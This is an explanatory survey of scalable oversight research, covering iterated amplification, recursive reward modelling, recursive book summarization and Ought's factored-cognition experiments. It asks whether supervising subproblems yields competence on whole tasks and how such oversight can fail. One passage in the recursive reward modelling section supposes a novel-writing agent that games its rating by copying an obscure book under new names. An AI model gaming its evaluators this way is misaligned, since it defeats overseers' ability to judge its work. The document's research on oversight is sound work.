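# Does training on verified subproblems produce competence on the whole task?

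## The assumption and the terms needed to test it

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems doing work that people cannot easily judge. Training a system requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can do this for the game of Go, and a person can do it for photograph labels. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of tasks that have no such judge. It calls them "beyond human scale" because no single person can do the work or take in enough of it to assess someone else's. Waiting for results, such as several years of growth figures, does provide a signal, but very slowly.

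More ordinary tasks raise the same difficulty. Anyone who wants to rate a summary of a novel has to read the novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that collecting data that way would cost more than 50 times as much as their own method, in which people dealt only with short pieces. In mathematics, Mohammed Abouzaid, who is on a team that grades AI systems' attempts at proofs, says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the results can be difficult to check. Checking also takes more work with each generation of models, because the output gets longer and more complex. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave committees of three people 3,957 questions of the kind that oversight involves, from fact-checking to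 spotting deception. Without help, the committees answered 62.5% of them correctly.

One response is to split the task into pieces that people can check, and to supervise those. Ought, a research organisation that worked on machine reasoning, presents the idea as a thought experiment in its project description *Factored Cognition*. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a hard question and may hand up to 100 subtasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes and, in the extended version, 100 copies of its own. The question is how much these helpers could do together if none of them knew the big picture. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives a more practical example, a literature review on iron supplements. The review involves questions such as "Did this study look at people like me?", "Was it a randomised trial?" and "Is the risk of bias low enough?" Each question is short and makes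 sense by itself, so a person can demonstrate an answer or mark one. Ought also saw an advantage in not grading the system on final results, since it would then have no final score to game.

Proposals of this kind assume that if people supervise every part of a task well, the resulting system will do the whole task well. So far this assumption has mattered mainly in research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. But some plans for the near future depend on the assumption. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) names scalable oversight, with decomposition as its example, as one of two leading candidates for training AI agents to do safety research that people cannot grade reliably.

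### Two functions on strings

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a language model 25 simple functions on strings of letters. The functions had meaningless names such as `func_16`, so the names didn't reveal what the functions did. One function, called g here, deletes the vowels, so g("banana") is "bnn". Another, f, shrinks any run of the same letter to a single letter, so f("bnn") is "bn".

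Applying g or f to one string is a *part task*, a single subproblem that a supervisor can check on its own. The request f(g("banana")) is a *whole task* because solving it requires both parts, g first and then f, which gives "bn". Applying f first leaves "banana" unchanged because it has no doubled letters, and applying g then gives "bnn", which is wrong. *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines* (2024) illustrates the same mistake with a cook who tries to fry potatoes whole before chopping them.

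A *decomposition* is a way of splitting a whole task into part tasks, with a rule for combining their answers. A *dependency graph* lays the decomposition out as a diagram in which each node is a part task and each arrow passes one part's output to another as input. For the example it is a simple chain:

"banana" → delete vowels → "bnn" → shrink runs → "bn"

The *interface* is the point where the output of one part becomes the input of the next. Here, f receives the string "bnn" at the interface. Suppose f's training examples were all ordinary English words. A model that scored perfectly on f might still fail on "bnn", which looks like none of them. The training data would then have poor *coverage*, meaning that they don't represent well the situations that arise when a model solves a whole task.

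He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, make the interface explicit by splitting the work at each node in two:

input = ψ(local details, outputs of the nodes that feed this one)

output = skill(input)

The local details are what the problem specifies, such as how far to rotate a string. The function ψ builds the input, and the skill acts on that input. In a part task, the supervisor supplies the finished input, so practice on part tasks exercises the skill but not ψ, although the whole task needs both.

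Chains are the easy case for ψ because each step uses the latest result. Suppose instead that "banana" is the input to two branches. One deletes the vowels and gives "bnn", and the other reverses the string and gives "ananab". A third function interlaces the two results, taking a letter from each in turn until both run out, and gives "bannnanab". The graph has three nodes, with arrows from the deletion and the reversal to the interlacing. Either branch may go first, so a step-by-step solution is any ordering of the nodes that respects the arrows. At the merge, the solver has to retrieve the result of the branch that finished earlier and put it in the right slot. Swapping the slots changes the answer to "abnnannab". The models of He and colleagues had more trouble with graphs that branch and merge than with chains.

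*Compositional generalization* is getting f(g(x)) right after seeing f and g only separately or in other combinations. Experimenters have to define a new combination carefully. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses 24 of the string functions, counts a combination as new only if it appears in neither stage of training, though its functions may have appeared elsewhere. *Length generalization* is success on tasks with more steps than any in training, such as f(g(f(x))) after training on nothing longer than f(g(x)).

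Perfect accuracy on the parts guarantees neither. Imagine a training set with a million examples of f alone and a million of g alone. At least two rules fit all of them. One is to start at the innermost bracket and work outwards. Another is to find one function name, apply that function to the string and ignore everything else. Every training example contains exactly one function name, so the two rules agree on all two million, and more examples of the same sort would not separate them. They disagree on f(g("banana")). Which rule the model learns depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. A model could plausibly learn the second rule. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, ignoring the composition made up more than half the failures of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned only single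 functions.

### How a model learns the parts

Most of the relevant experiments take a pretrained language model, which has already learned to continue text from a very large collection, and train it further. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate given answers or worked solutions. To teach g, a developer supplies many strings, each with its vowel-free version. A person or program must first produce the solutions, which is the difficulty with tasks beyond human scale.

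*Reinforcement learning* (RL) needs only a way to score answers. The model tries many answers, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and training makes similar answers more frequent. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from that problem, because no attempt is better than the others.

An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is right. On f(g("banana")), it is 1 for "bn" and 0 for anything else. An attempt that deletes the vowels correctly but makes a mistake at the last letter gets 0, the same as gibberish, while a lucky guess gets 1. *Process supervision* labels or rewards individual steps, so it would credit "bnn" as a correct first step whatever came after it.

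A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. After writing "bnn", the model can read it back while it works on f. A model that answers at once has to carry out both operations inside the network, leaving no written steps for it or a supervisor to read.

### Four meanings of "the parts compose"

People who say that good parts make a good whole may have any of four things in mind.

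One is *outside assembly*, in which a program or a team of people keeps the dependency graph, calls a trained model on each node and passes the results along. The model that computes g needs no information about f. A system with a 1% error rate per step should fail after about 100 steps, but *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that completed more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, without a mistake. It split the puzzle into minimal subtasks and took a vote on each. Wu and colleagues also used outside assembly for their book summaries. A program cut each book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters in the largest case) summarised the passages and then summarised the summaries. The finished texts often missed important details or the broader context, and matched human-written summaries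 for only about 5% of books.

*Unaided transfer* requires more of the model. A developer trains it only on the parts, then tests it on the whole task without a helper. The model sees many examples of f and many of g in training, but doesn't see f(g(x)) until the test.

In *training on assembled answers*, someone uses outside assembly to work out that f(g("banana")) is "bn", pairs the question with that answer, and trains a model on many such pairs. The model is trained on whole tasks, with only the supervision coming from parts. Iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, is based on this method.

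Finally, a *combined verdict* is a judgement of a whole piece of work, derived by some rule from people's judgements of each part. The work may come from a model, a person or a committee, and a combined verdict doesn't require that anything was trained on the parts.

Each of these claims can hold where another fails, but they are easy to confuse because the same slogan covers them all. He and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on single operations from a task that branches and merges. The model performed close to perfectly on single operations, but on whole problems its accuracy fell almost to zero as the problems grew longer. Unaided transfer failed, but outside assembly had much of what it needs, because a program that tracked the graph would have called the model only for single operations, which it did well. Small errors would still add up over many calls,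 which is why the million-step system needed voting. The Towers of Hanoi result is therefore not evidence for unaided transfer, nor is Qwen3-4B's failure on long problems evidence against a scheme that keeps its program running.

The reverse case can occur when the program combines the calls badly. Suppose the model answers the call to g with "The result is bnn", and the program passes that entire sentence to f. The model answers each call correctly, but the final answer is nonsense. A single model that has learned to read nested brackets doesn't need a program to pass text between calls, so it could avoid this error and answer "bn".

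Training on assembled wholes can also work better than training on parts. *Composition-RL* (2026) compares RL on ordinary mathematics problems with RL on chained pairs, in which the second problem requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached about 40% with ordinary training and 69% with chained pairs, while a 30-billion-parameter model reached 58% and 78%. Adding wholes may require relatively few examples. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that already had the separate skills needed less than a tenth of the combined examples to start putting them together.

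However, correct assembled answers do not determine what a model will learn from them. Christiano and colleagues discard the decomposition after training, and expect that the model may solve the task in a quite different way, using shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They see this as an advantage, since working through the pieces can be very slow. But it also means that what the model learns again depends on its inductive bias. A model that has memorised the answers for common pairs of functions fits its training data as well as one that has learned to combine any two.

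Combined verdicts can be wrong even when the verdict on each step is right, as the string example shows. Suppose a solver correctly claims that f("banana") is "banana" and g("banana") is "bnn", then submits "bnn" as the value of f(g("banana")). A checker who marks the two steps separately approves both, but the answer is wrong because f should have received the output of g. If the checker also confirms that every step takes its input from the right place, the combined verdict becomes sound. Mathematical proofs can be checked this way. Combined verdicts can succeed there even where the other senses give no help, because a careful reader can confirm, line by line, a proof that neither the reader nor a model trained on single lines could have found.

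Most work that needs oversight has no such complete list of checks. Bowkis and colleagues argue that individually correct safety studies can still produce a badly wrong overall assessment if they share assumptions and whoever combines them treats their uncertainties as independent. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini break questions into subtasks, gave people the ones it was unsure of, and let the model combine the answers. Compared with people working unassisted, accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual search questions, but did not rise on three tests of spotting deception. The experiment covered only 191 questions, so the individual figures are rough. Xu and colleagues plausibly attribute the contrast to the subtasks, which divided up what a conversation was about but left out whether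 the AI in it was deceiving anyone.

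## How oversight schemes turn supervised subproblems into a training signal

Iterated amplification (2018), recursive reward modelling (2018) and a 2021 experiment on summarizing novels set the pattern for supervising a task through its parts. Their experiments used models far weaker than current ones, but they are still worth examining because each combines the parts at a different point, which determines what the model itself has to be able to do.

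### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues begin with an overseer, H, who can split a hard question even when unable to answer it, and a model, X, which at the start answers at random. H may consult several copies of X. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for this team, and they train X to predict the team's answers. On the string question from the previous section, one round goes like this:

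1. A program draws a question, f(g("banana")), from a large pool.
2. H asks for g("banana"), and a copy of X answers "bnn".
3. H reads this and asks for f("bnn"), and another copy of X answers "bn".
4. H gives "bn" as the answer to the original question.
5. Training adjusts X so that it becomes more likely to answer "bn" when it sees f(g("banana")) by itself.

H asks the sub-questions one after another, so H can use earlier answers in later questions. H plays the role of ψ in the notation of He and colleagues.

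A person couldn't do this for millions of questions, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate H. Four processes run in parallel. H answers some questions with X's help while a program records every sub-question, sub-answer and final answer. H′ trains on these records. H′ answers many more questions with X's help. X trains on those answers. H′ should need much less data than X, because it only learns how to split questions and combine answers. But it has to keep training, since X's sub-answers change as X improves.

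Early in training, X's sub-answers are useless, but H can answer the simplest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X to answer questions one step harder, and X learns those answers too. H working with X only has to do somewhat better than X does alone for X to learn from the difference, so nobody has to supply the correct answer to a hard question. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H.

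In step 5, X trains on a whole question and its answer, so the scheme doesn't rely on unaided transfer, which failed for Qwen3-4B on long problems. But it needs X to reliably answer every kind of sub-question that H asks. If poor coverage leads X to get f("bnn") wrong, H will build the mistake into the answer to f(g("banana")), and X will train on that answer as if it were correct.

Christiano and colleagues explicitly require this coverage. Whoever designs the system has to construct a pool that includes the questions people care about and all the sub-questions that come up in answering them. This is easy for 25 string functions but looks much harder for their example of a realistic task, comparing two designs for a transit system, where the sub-questions range from interest rates to the reliability of particular bus or train routes.

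The scheme also depends on the overseer's abilities. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that people can identify clear smaller components of a task and can do very small instances of it themselves. In its example, a person could split the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways in which those attacks might interact. An overseer who forgot about the interactions would train X on an incomplete defence, even if every sub-answer was correct.

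### Five tasks with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five algorithmic tasks:

- Given a shuffle of 64 items, say where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the shuffle.
- Given a list of 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z), find the value of one variable.
- Given a function on strings of six binary digits, add up its values over all strings that match a pattern with wildcards.
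- Given a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links, find the distance between two points.
- Given several separate trees, find the label of the tree that contains a certain point.

The shuffle shows how the splitting works. If σ(x) is the position of item x after one shuffle, then

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find where an item goes after 13 shuffles, H asks X where it goes after 6, asks where an item in that position goes after another 6, and looks up where the last shuffle sends it. The look-up is a "primitive question", which a program always answers correctly. X answers the other two questions. It is a small Transformer (the standard type of network behind language models) with six layers for processing the problem and three for producing the answer.

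The experiments compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the same kind of model trains on an answer key. Amplification learned all five tasks with, at worst, a modest slowdown. It took about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X had to produce the training answers. But it needed far less outside help. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct examples, whereas amplification used the splitting procedure between 6,000 times (for the variable definitions) and 24,000 times (for distances in the network). OpenAI describes the aim as matching supervised learning with less information, not surpassing it.

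Covering the subproblems took some care even here. The answers for every larger number of shuffles depend on the answers for 2 and 3, but if the number had been drawn uniformly from 2 to 63, only about 3% of the questions would have been about 2 or 3 shuffles. Christiano and colleagues instead picked how many binary digits the number would have first, which made questions about 2 or 3 shuffles as common as questions about 32 to 63.

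Accuracy fell at each level. The team needs several correct answers from X to get one harder question right, so it was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below. X in turn was less accurate than the team it was imitating. However, a good combining rule can also remove errors. In the network task, H gets two candidates for the next point on the route and checks that each is a neighbour of the starting point. If both are, H asks X about distances and keeps the closer one. The combined answer can therefore be better than X's first suggestion. When the sub-answers contradict each other, H returns a question mark instead of guessing.

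These experiments left out most of what makes oversight difficult. No person took part, and a hand-written program split the problems using fixed rules known to be correct. Computers could already solve these problems, and the test problems were no larger than those in training. The results are good evidence that a model can learn stably from targets it helped produce, which was not obvious beforehand, but, as Christiano and colleagues say, they are not evidence that people can split real problems.

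### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) applies recursion to judging work instead of producing it. In ordinary reward modelling, people give feedback on an AI agent's output, for example by choosing the better of two attempts. A separate reward model learns to predict this feedback, and the agent then trains by RL to get high scores from that model. The method works only if people can judge the output.

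The recursive version starts with an agent, A₁, whose task a person can judge unaided. Once trained, A₁ helps the person evaluate A₂, which has a harder task. A₂ then helps evaluate A₃, and so on. Leike and colleagues imagine an agent that writes fantasy novels. The user rates its novels without reading every one, relying on assistants that summarise the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The writing agent trains on these ratings. Each assistant has an easier task than the writing agent and was also trained by reward modelling.

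Leike and colleagues call the scheme an instance of iterated amplification, but it combines the parts when judging the work rather than when producing it. The novel-writing agent writes complete novels from the start and receives an outcome reward for each, so it never has to assemble a novel from skills it learned separately. The user must combine reports on aspects of a book into a verdict on the whole book.

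The list of aspects therefore has to be exhaustive, because the agent may optimise any omitted aspect in an arbitrary direction. For instance, if the list omits originality, an agent writing a novel could copy an obscure old book, change the names, and still do well on plot, spelling, characters and prose. A human editor might miss this once, but RL would then reinforce the copying because it earned a high rating. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to split the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits, which helps only if the second agent can spot the omission.

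They also assume that evaluating an outcome is usually easier than producing it. For example, a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can be very hard to find but is quick to check. The assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may take as much work as finding it. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce.

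The 2018 paper leaves open whether errors accumulate. A mistake by A₁ can distort the ratings that A₂ learns from, and A₂ then helps to rate A₃. If every stage kept such errors within bounds, one could argue by induction, as in a mathematical proof, that every agent in the series is aligned with the user's intentions. But the paper is a research proposal with no experiments on the recursive scheme, so it gives no reason to believe that they stay within bounds.

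### Recursive book summarization

Wu and colleagues' paper was the first of the three in which people supervised a difficult language task, summarizing books. A fixed program split an average book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words each, which formed the leaves of a tree. One model wrote the summaries at every level. It summarized each passage, then combined those summaries 10 to 13 at a time at the next level, and usually took four rounds in all to reach a single summary. The model also received earlier summaries from the same level, so that it had some context for a passage from the middle of a novel.

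Training began with only the opening passages of each book, then expanded to the "first subtree", which adds the one summary that combines those passages, and finally to the full tree. At each node, labellers either wrote a summary for the model to imitate or chose the better of two that it had produced, and the choices trained a reward model for RL. No reward passed between nodes, so a passage summary got no reward for being useful higher in the tree.

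The labellers also judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries. A summary that faithfully repeated a mistake from a lower-level summary could therefore earn full marks for accuracy. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to judge against the book itself, with the lower-level summaries as an aid, but decided against it because their models could read only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time and because checking against the book would have made the labellers' job harder.

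The 175-billion-parameter model trained only on first subtrees had never practised on the upper levels of the tree or on anything past a book's opening, yet its whole-book summaries were about as good as those of the model trained on full trees. On BookSum, a benchmark of book summaries, it scored slightly higher for word overlap with the reference summaries (43.2 against 41.5). This transfer is probably the most encouraging result in the three papers, but it was fairly easy because every node involves the same kind of task, shortening a text, and the program handled all the interfaces.

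It is unclear why practice on the full tree didn't help. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have had too little practice on passages, which made up only about a third of its RL tasks but most of the work in a real book. The labels for the upper levels were also noisier, because labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. Wu and colleagues also could not rule out a bug. The result is therefore weak evidence against training near the top of a tree.

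For the final test, two labellers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated other summaries from 1 to 7. About 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, matching human work, and more than 15% received a 5, but the model's average was well below the human average. Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than summaries at individual nodes, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from lower nodes to higher ones.

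One such error started with a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for a character's hand. The model saw only that passage and reported a proposal of marriage, but the wider chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. Other failures occur even when every step is reasonable. A novel may build up a resentment through many small details, each too minor for its chapter summary, so the theme is missing from the summaries. Whether a better split would have preserved it depends on which tasks can be split.

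Wu and colleagues describe their method as a version of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition. However, they left out the defining step of iterated amplification, which here would have meant training a model to go directly from a book to a summary. That would have required a model that could read a whole book. Without this step, they still needed the decomposition to summarize books after training.

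### What researchers have built since

Long inputs are no longer much of an obstacle. GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) can process 272,000 tokens at once, enough for a typical novel. But *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) listed iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. The closest thing to one level of recursive reward modelling may be CriticGPT, a 2024 model that writes critiques to help people assess another model's work. According to Shi and colleagues, individual people did better with CriticGPT than without it, but no better than CriticGPT alone.

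*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) adds more levels of critique. One critic compares two answers to a question, another compares two critiques, and further levels can be added in the same way. As in recursive reward modelling, each level is meant to make judging easier. But every critic deals with the whole question, so there are no separate aspects to combine or forget.

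A scheme that does combine partial judgements comes from Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*. Imagine a medical question with four possible diagnoses, each from a different specialty. No available doctor can pick the right one, but a cardiologist can say whether it is the heart condition. For each question, the scheme chooses one specialist at random and asks only about that specialist's option. A "no" marks one option as wrong. A model that chose this option has made a mistake, while a model that avoided it may be right or may have picked another wrong option. The random choice of specialist makes it possible to correct for this luck:

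accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Here K is the number of options and q is the share of questions on which the model avoided the option the specialist ruled out. With four options and q = 90%, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

The formula gives the right accuracy on average, but it needs more data than an ordinary answer key, almost four times as many judgements in this example for the same precision. Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to score designs in an automatic search for better AI agents, and the resulting agents performed better. However, the estimate applies only to a model's average accuracy and can't show whether a particular patient's diagnosis is right. The method also requires a list of options in which exactly one is correct and each has its own expert, and much of the work that needs oversight doesn't come in that form.

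The recursive call itself has been used more, mostly to handle long inputs. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), a model receives a long text as a variable in a programming environment and writes code that splits the text, calls a model on the pieces and combines the answers. On a test that requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. With the programming environment but no further model calls, it scored 43.9. One level of calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini raised the score to 58.0, and three levels raised it to 76.0. The code accounted for more of the gain than the recursion did, though the test had only 20 questions.

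Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 recorded runs of a much larger model. The smaller model's scores on four long-text tasks rose by a median of 28%. The researchers trained it to write the code and make the calls, because they thought answering a call takes little more than general reasoning ability. Wu and colleagues had earlier used a fixed program to split the task and trained the model only to answer. The shift from training answers to training code and calls makes sense if current models can already do most of the parts. But no person judged the parts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so it provides little evidence about supervising tasks that people cannot judge.

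More levels of recursion do not always help. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the method, deeper recursion lowered accuracy and greatly increased running times. With two levels of calls, DeepSeek v3.2 spent more than 12 minutes on one question about how often certain labels occurred, then printed its tallies instead of an answer in the required form. Other calls produced physical constants from the model's training instead of searching the text. The model could count and search, but in both cases the calls did not pass the right information between levels.

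Developers can also train a model on recursive runs directly. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) describes a design in which the model writes out a sub-question, and a fresh copy solves it without seeing the rest of the work and returns only the answer. A small model trained this way to evaluate positions in Go on a 4×4 board was more accurate than a model with an ordinary chain of thought, and it did better on searches longer than those in training.

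*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of training on separate subproblems. The paper compares two six-layer Transformers trained on the same worked solutions to expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with each result reduced to its last digit. One was trained on each solution as a single long text, and the other on one subproblem at a time, including the steps where the solver calls for another subproblem to be solved and uses the answer. Both were nearly perfect on solutions no longer than those in training. On solutions 1.5 to 2 times as long as the training limit, the model trained on separate subproblems got 99.6% right and the other got 14.2%.

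This happens because a long text contains accidental clues. A number that a subproblem needs may appear a few lines earlier, and a model can learn to copy it without learning the calculation. A model that sees only the subproblem has nothing to copy. However, the guarantee that Yang, Li and colleagues prove covers only subproblems that appeared in training. On solutions more than five times the training limit, where some subproblems were longer than any in training, accuracy fell to 76.4%. For much the same reason, iterated amplification depends on training that covers the sub-questions. The experiment also gives some reason for caution about discarding the decomposition after training, but it compared two kinds of written solution, whereas iterated amplification trains on answers alone.

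A decomposition can also serve as just a hint. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model learns to list sub-questions without solving them. A second model receives the list with the original question and answers the whole question. No one has to check the sub-answers, but someone then needs another way to check the final answer.

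The table compares the three original schemes with two of their successors, using the four senses of "compose" from the previous section.

| Scheme | What receives supervision | Who combines the parts | Does the model train on wholes? | Sense of "compose" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification (Christiano and colleagues) | How the overseer splits questions and combines answers | The overseer, or a model that imitates the overseer | Yes, on whole questions with assembled answers | Training on assembled answers |
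| Recursive reward modelling (Leike and colleagues) | The assistants' reports, and finished work that the user rates with their help | The user | Yes, on complete outputs with a reward for each | Combined verdict |
| Book summarization (Wu and colleagues) | The summary at each node, judged against the text given to the model | A program joins the summaries and the model condenses them | No, it never goes directly from a book to a summary | Outside assembly |
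| Partitioned supervision (Yin and colleagues) | One option per question, judged by one specialist | A formula, across many questions | No, but a search for better agents uses scores on whole questions | Combined verdict, on average accuracy only |
| Recursive language models (Zhang and colleagues) | In the fine-tuned version, the code that splits the text and makes the calls | The code that the model writes | In part, on recorded runs of the top-level model | Outside assembly |

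## Which tasks can be split into subproblems without loss

All the schemes in the table need someone or something to split the work, so they are useful only where a good split exists. The *factored cognition hypothesis* is that good splits are common. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, state it loosely as the claim that people can solve complex thinking tasks by splitting them repeatedly into self-contained subtasks, each easier than the original. Making subtasks self-contained is demanding. If the task is a hard physics problem, someone who has never seen the problem and doesn't know that it involves physics should be able to solve each piece, whereas the members of an ordinary team all know what the team is working on.

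A split loses nothing if the combined answer is as good as the one a capable person would reach with all the information and plenty of time. In one sense such a split exists for anything a computer can do, because every computation consists of tiny steps. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, wrote a program that records how a person splits questions and reuses the record. Ought (2018) reports that after two short worked examples, the program could evaluate every other expression in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation.

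But the lambda calculus has fixed rules that determine what to do next, and nobody has such rules for an economic forecast or a literature review. The hypothesis is that people who each see only a fragment of the task can find a workable procedure without them.

### Ought's experiments with people

Ought first tested factored cognition, in which a problem is split into small pieces that are solved separately, with human participants because the language models of the time couldn't do open-ended reasoning. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admission test. Each participant saw one small piece of the work at a time, usually for 90 seconds. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one or two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought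 judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It expected that participants could solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but suspected that the sessions had not reached the most difficult part of the problem.

Another experiment that autumn replaced the tree of questions with a relay, in which programmers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that require some code. Each programmer had ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next. According to Goldhaber and Evans, 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

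This result is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it appears. The players spent a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone. Every player also saw the whole problem, so the relay tested working in short turns more than it tested splitting a problem into self-contained pieces. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone.

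In one chain of 41 players, a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. A participant who commented on the write-up remembered spending an entire turn reading ten pages of notes. The same person made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

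In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Splitting any interesting task had required enormous trees of subtasks, and Ought, like Leike and colleagues, thought evaluation was often easier. Experts or conventionally trained AI systems could also produce the answers by any method, as long as someone could evaluate them.

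In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the review proposed different answers, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts also gave competing answers to each question, and a different judge chose between them in the same way. Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. The trees of sub-questions still grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 42 sub-questions for more than two months without reaching an answer.

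The last and most careful experiment used much smaller trees. For each of 49 film reviews, an expert wrote a claim that was clearly true or clearly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, even if it was false, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if all its steps passed.

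Ought (2020) found that the judges could tell some true claims from false ones. With the best settings, the method approved 11 claims, of which 10 were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, for an overall accuracy of 69%. However, Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. In effect, they required every judge to give a step at least a 23% chance of being correct. Under a more ordinary rule, accuracy fell to 59%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle.

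Some of the errors show how a split can lose information. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the full review would realise that they were immature adults. Ought describes the general pattern with probabilities:

P(claim | quotation) > 0.6

P(claim | quotation and full review) < 0.1

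The evidence against such a claim could be scattered over 5,000 characters, but a rebuttal had to be a quotation of about 200 characters. Some true claims failed for a similar reason, since a reviewer can convey admiration over two paragraphs without stating it in any one sentence. Ought hoped that larger trees and rebuttals in the experts' own words would fix this, but had not tested either. Because the judges were also inconsistent, the experiment can't show how much the split itself reduced accuracy.

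Ought later built Elicit, an AI research assistant. In *AMA Ought*, a public question-and-answer session, Ought's staff said they still expected factored cognition to scale to a lot of knowledge work, including journalism and policy. They gave the example of reducing "Was this a double-blind study?" to questions about whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo. Answering such questions depends far less on context than judging a reviewer's tone does, so the poor results on film reviews are only weak evidence against using factored cognition this way.

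### One piece that nobody can split

Critics of the hypothesis agree that some work splits well, as on an assembly line, but they object to the claim that problems in general do. A plan that relies on splitting must keep splitting until every piece is small enough for one person. It fails if there is a single oversized piece that people cannot split without missing a crucial consideration. Suppose a project contains 200 pieces that need splitting, and people have a 99% chance of finding a good split for each, independently of the others. The chance of finding a good split for all 200 is about 13%.

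The critics take their evidence from ordinary work, such as a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs but not which details matter legally, and the lawyer doesn't know what to ask. An owner who was also an expert in contract law would probably get a better contract. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this sort of problem for centuries, but no general solution has appeared.

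Defenders reply that companies are a poor guide because employees have conflicting interests, while copies of one model need not. Economists do attribute much of the inefficiency of organisations to such conflicts. But even when people share a goal, they still have to find out how their requests burden each other and which contribution led to a success or a failure.

A better reply is that copies of a model need to work out a protocol only once, whereas a company has to train every new employee. Critics accept that this difference is real but doubt that it is enough, because designing a good protocol for a very large group may be as hard as the problem the group is supposed to solve.

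Defenders also point to scale, which is less persuasive. If each copy can ask two sub-questions and the process runs for 100 rounds, the tree represents about 2¹⁰⁰ copies, far more than any organisation has had members. But organisations seem to coordinate worse as they grow, and a larger tree has more places where a convincing mistake can start. If each copy passes on the answer that seems most convincing, such a mistake can reach the top even though every copy is honest.

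The relay experiment doesn't settle the disagreement. At least one defender had predicted that ten-minute turns would be close to useless on the harder puzzles, but was still hopeful about larger trees and longer turns.

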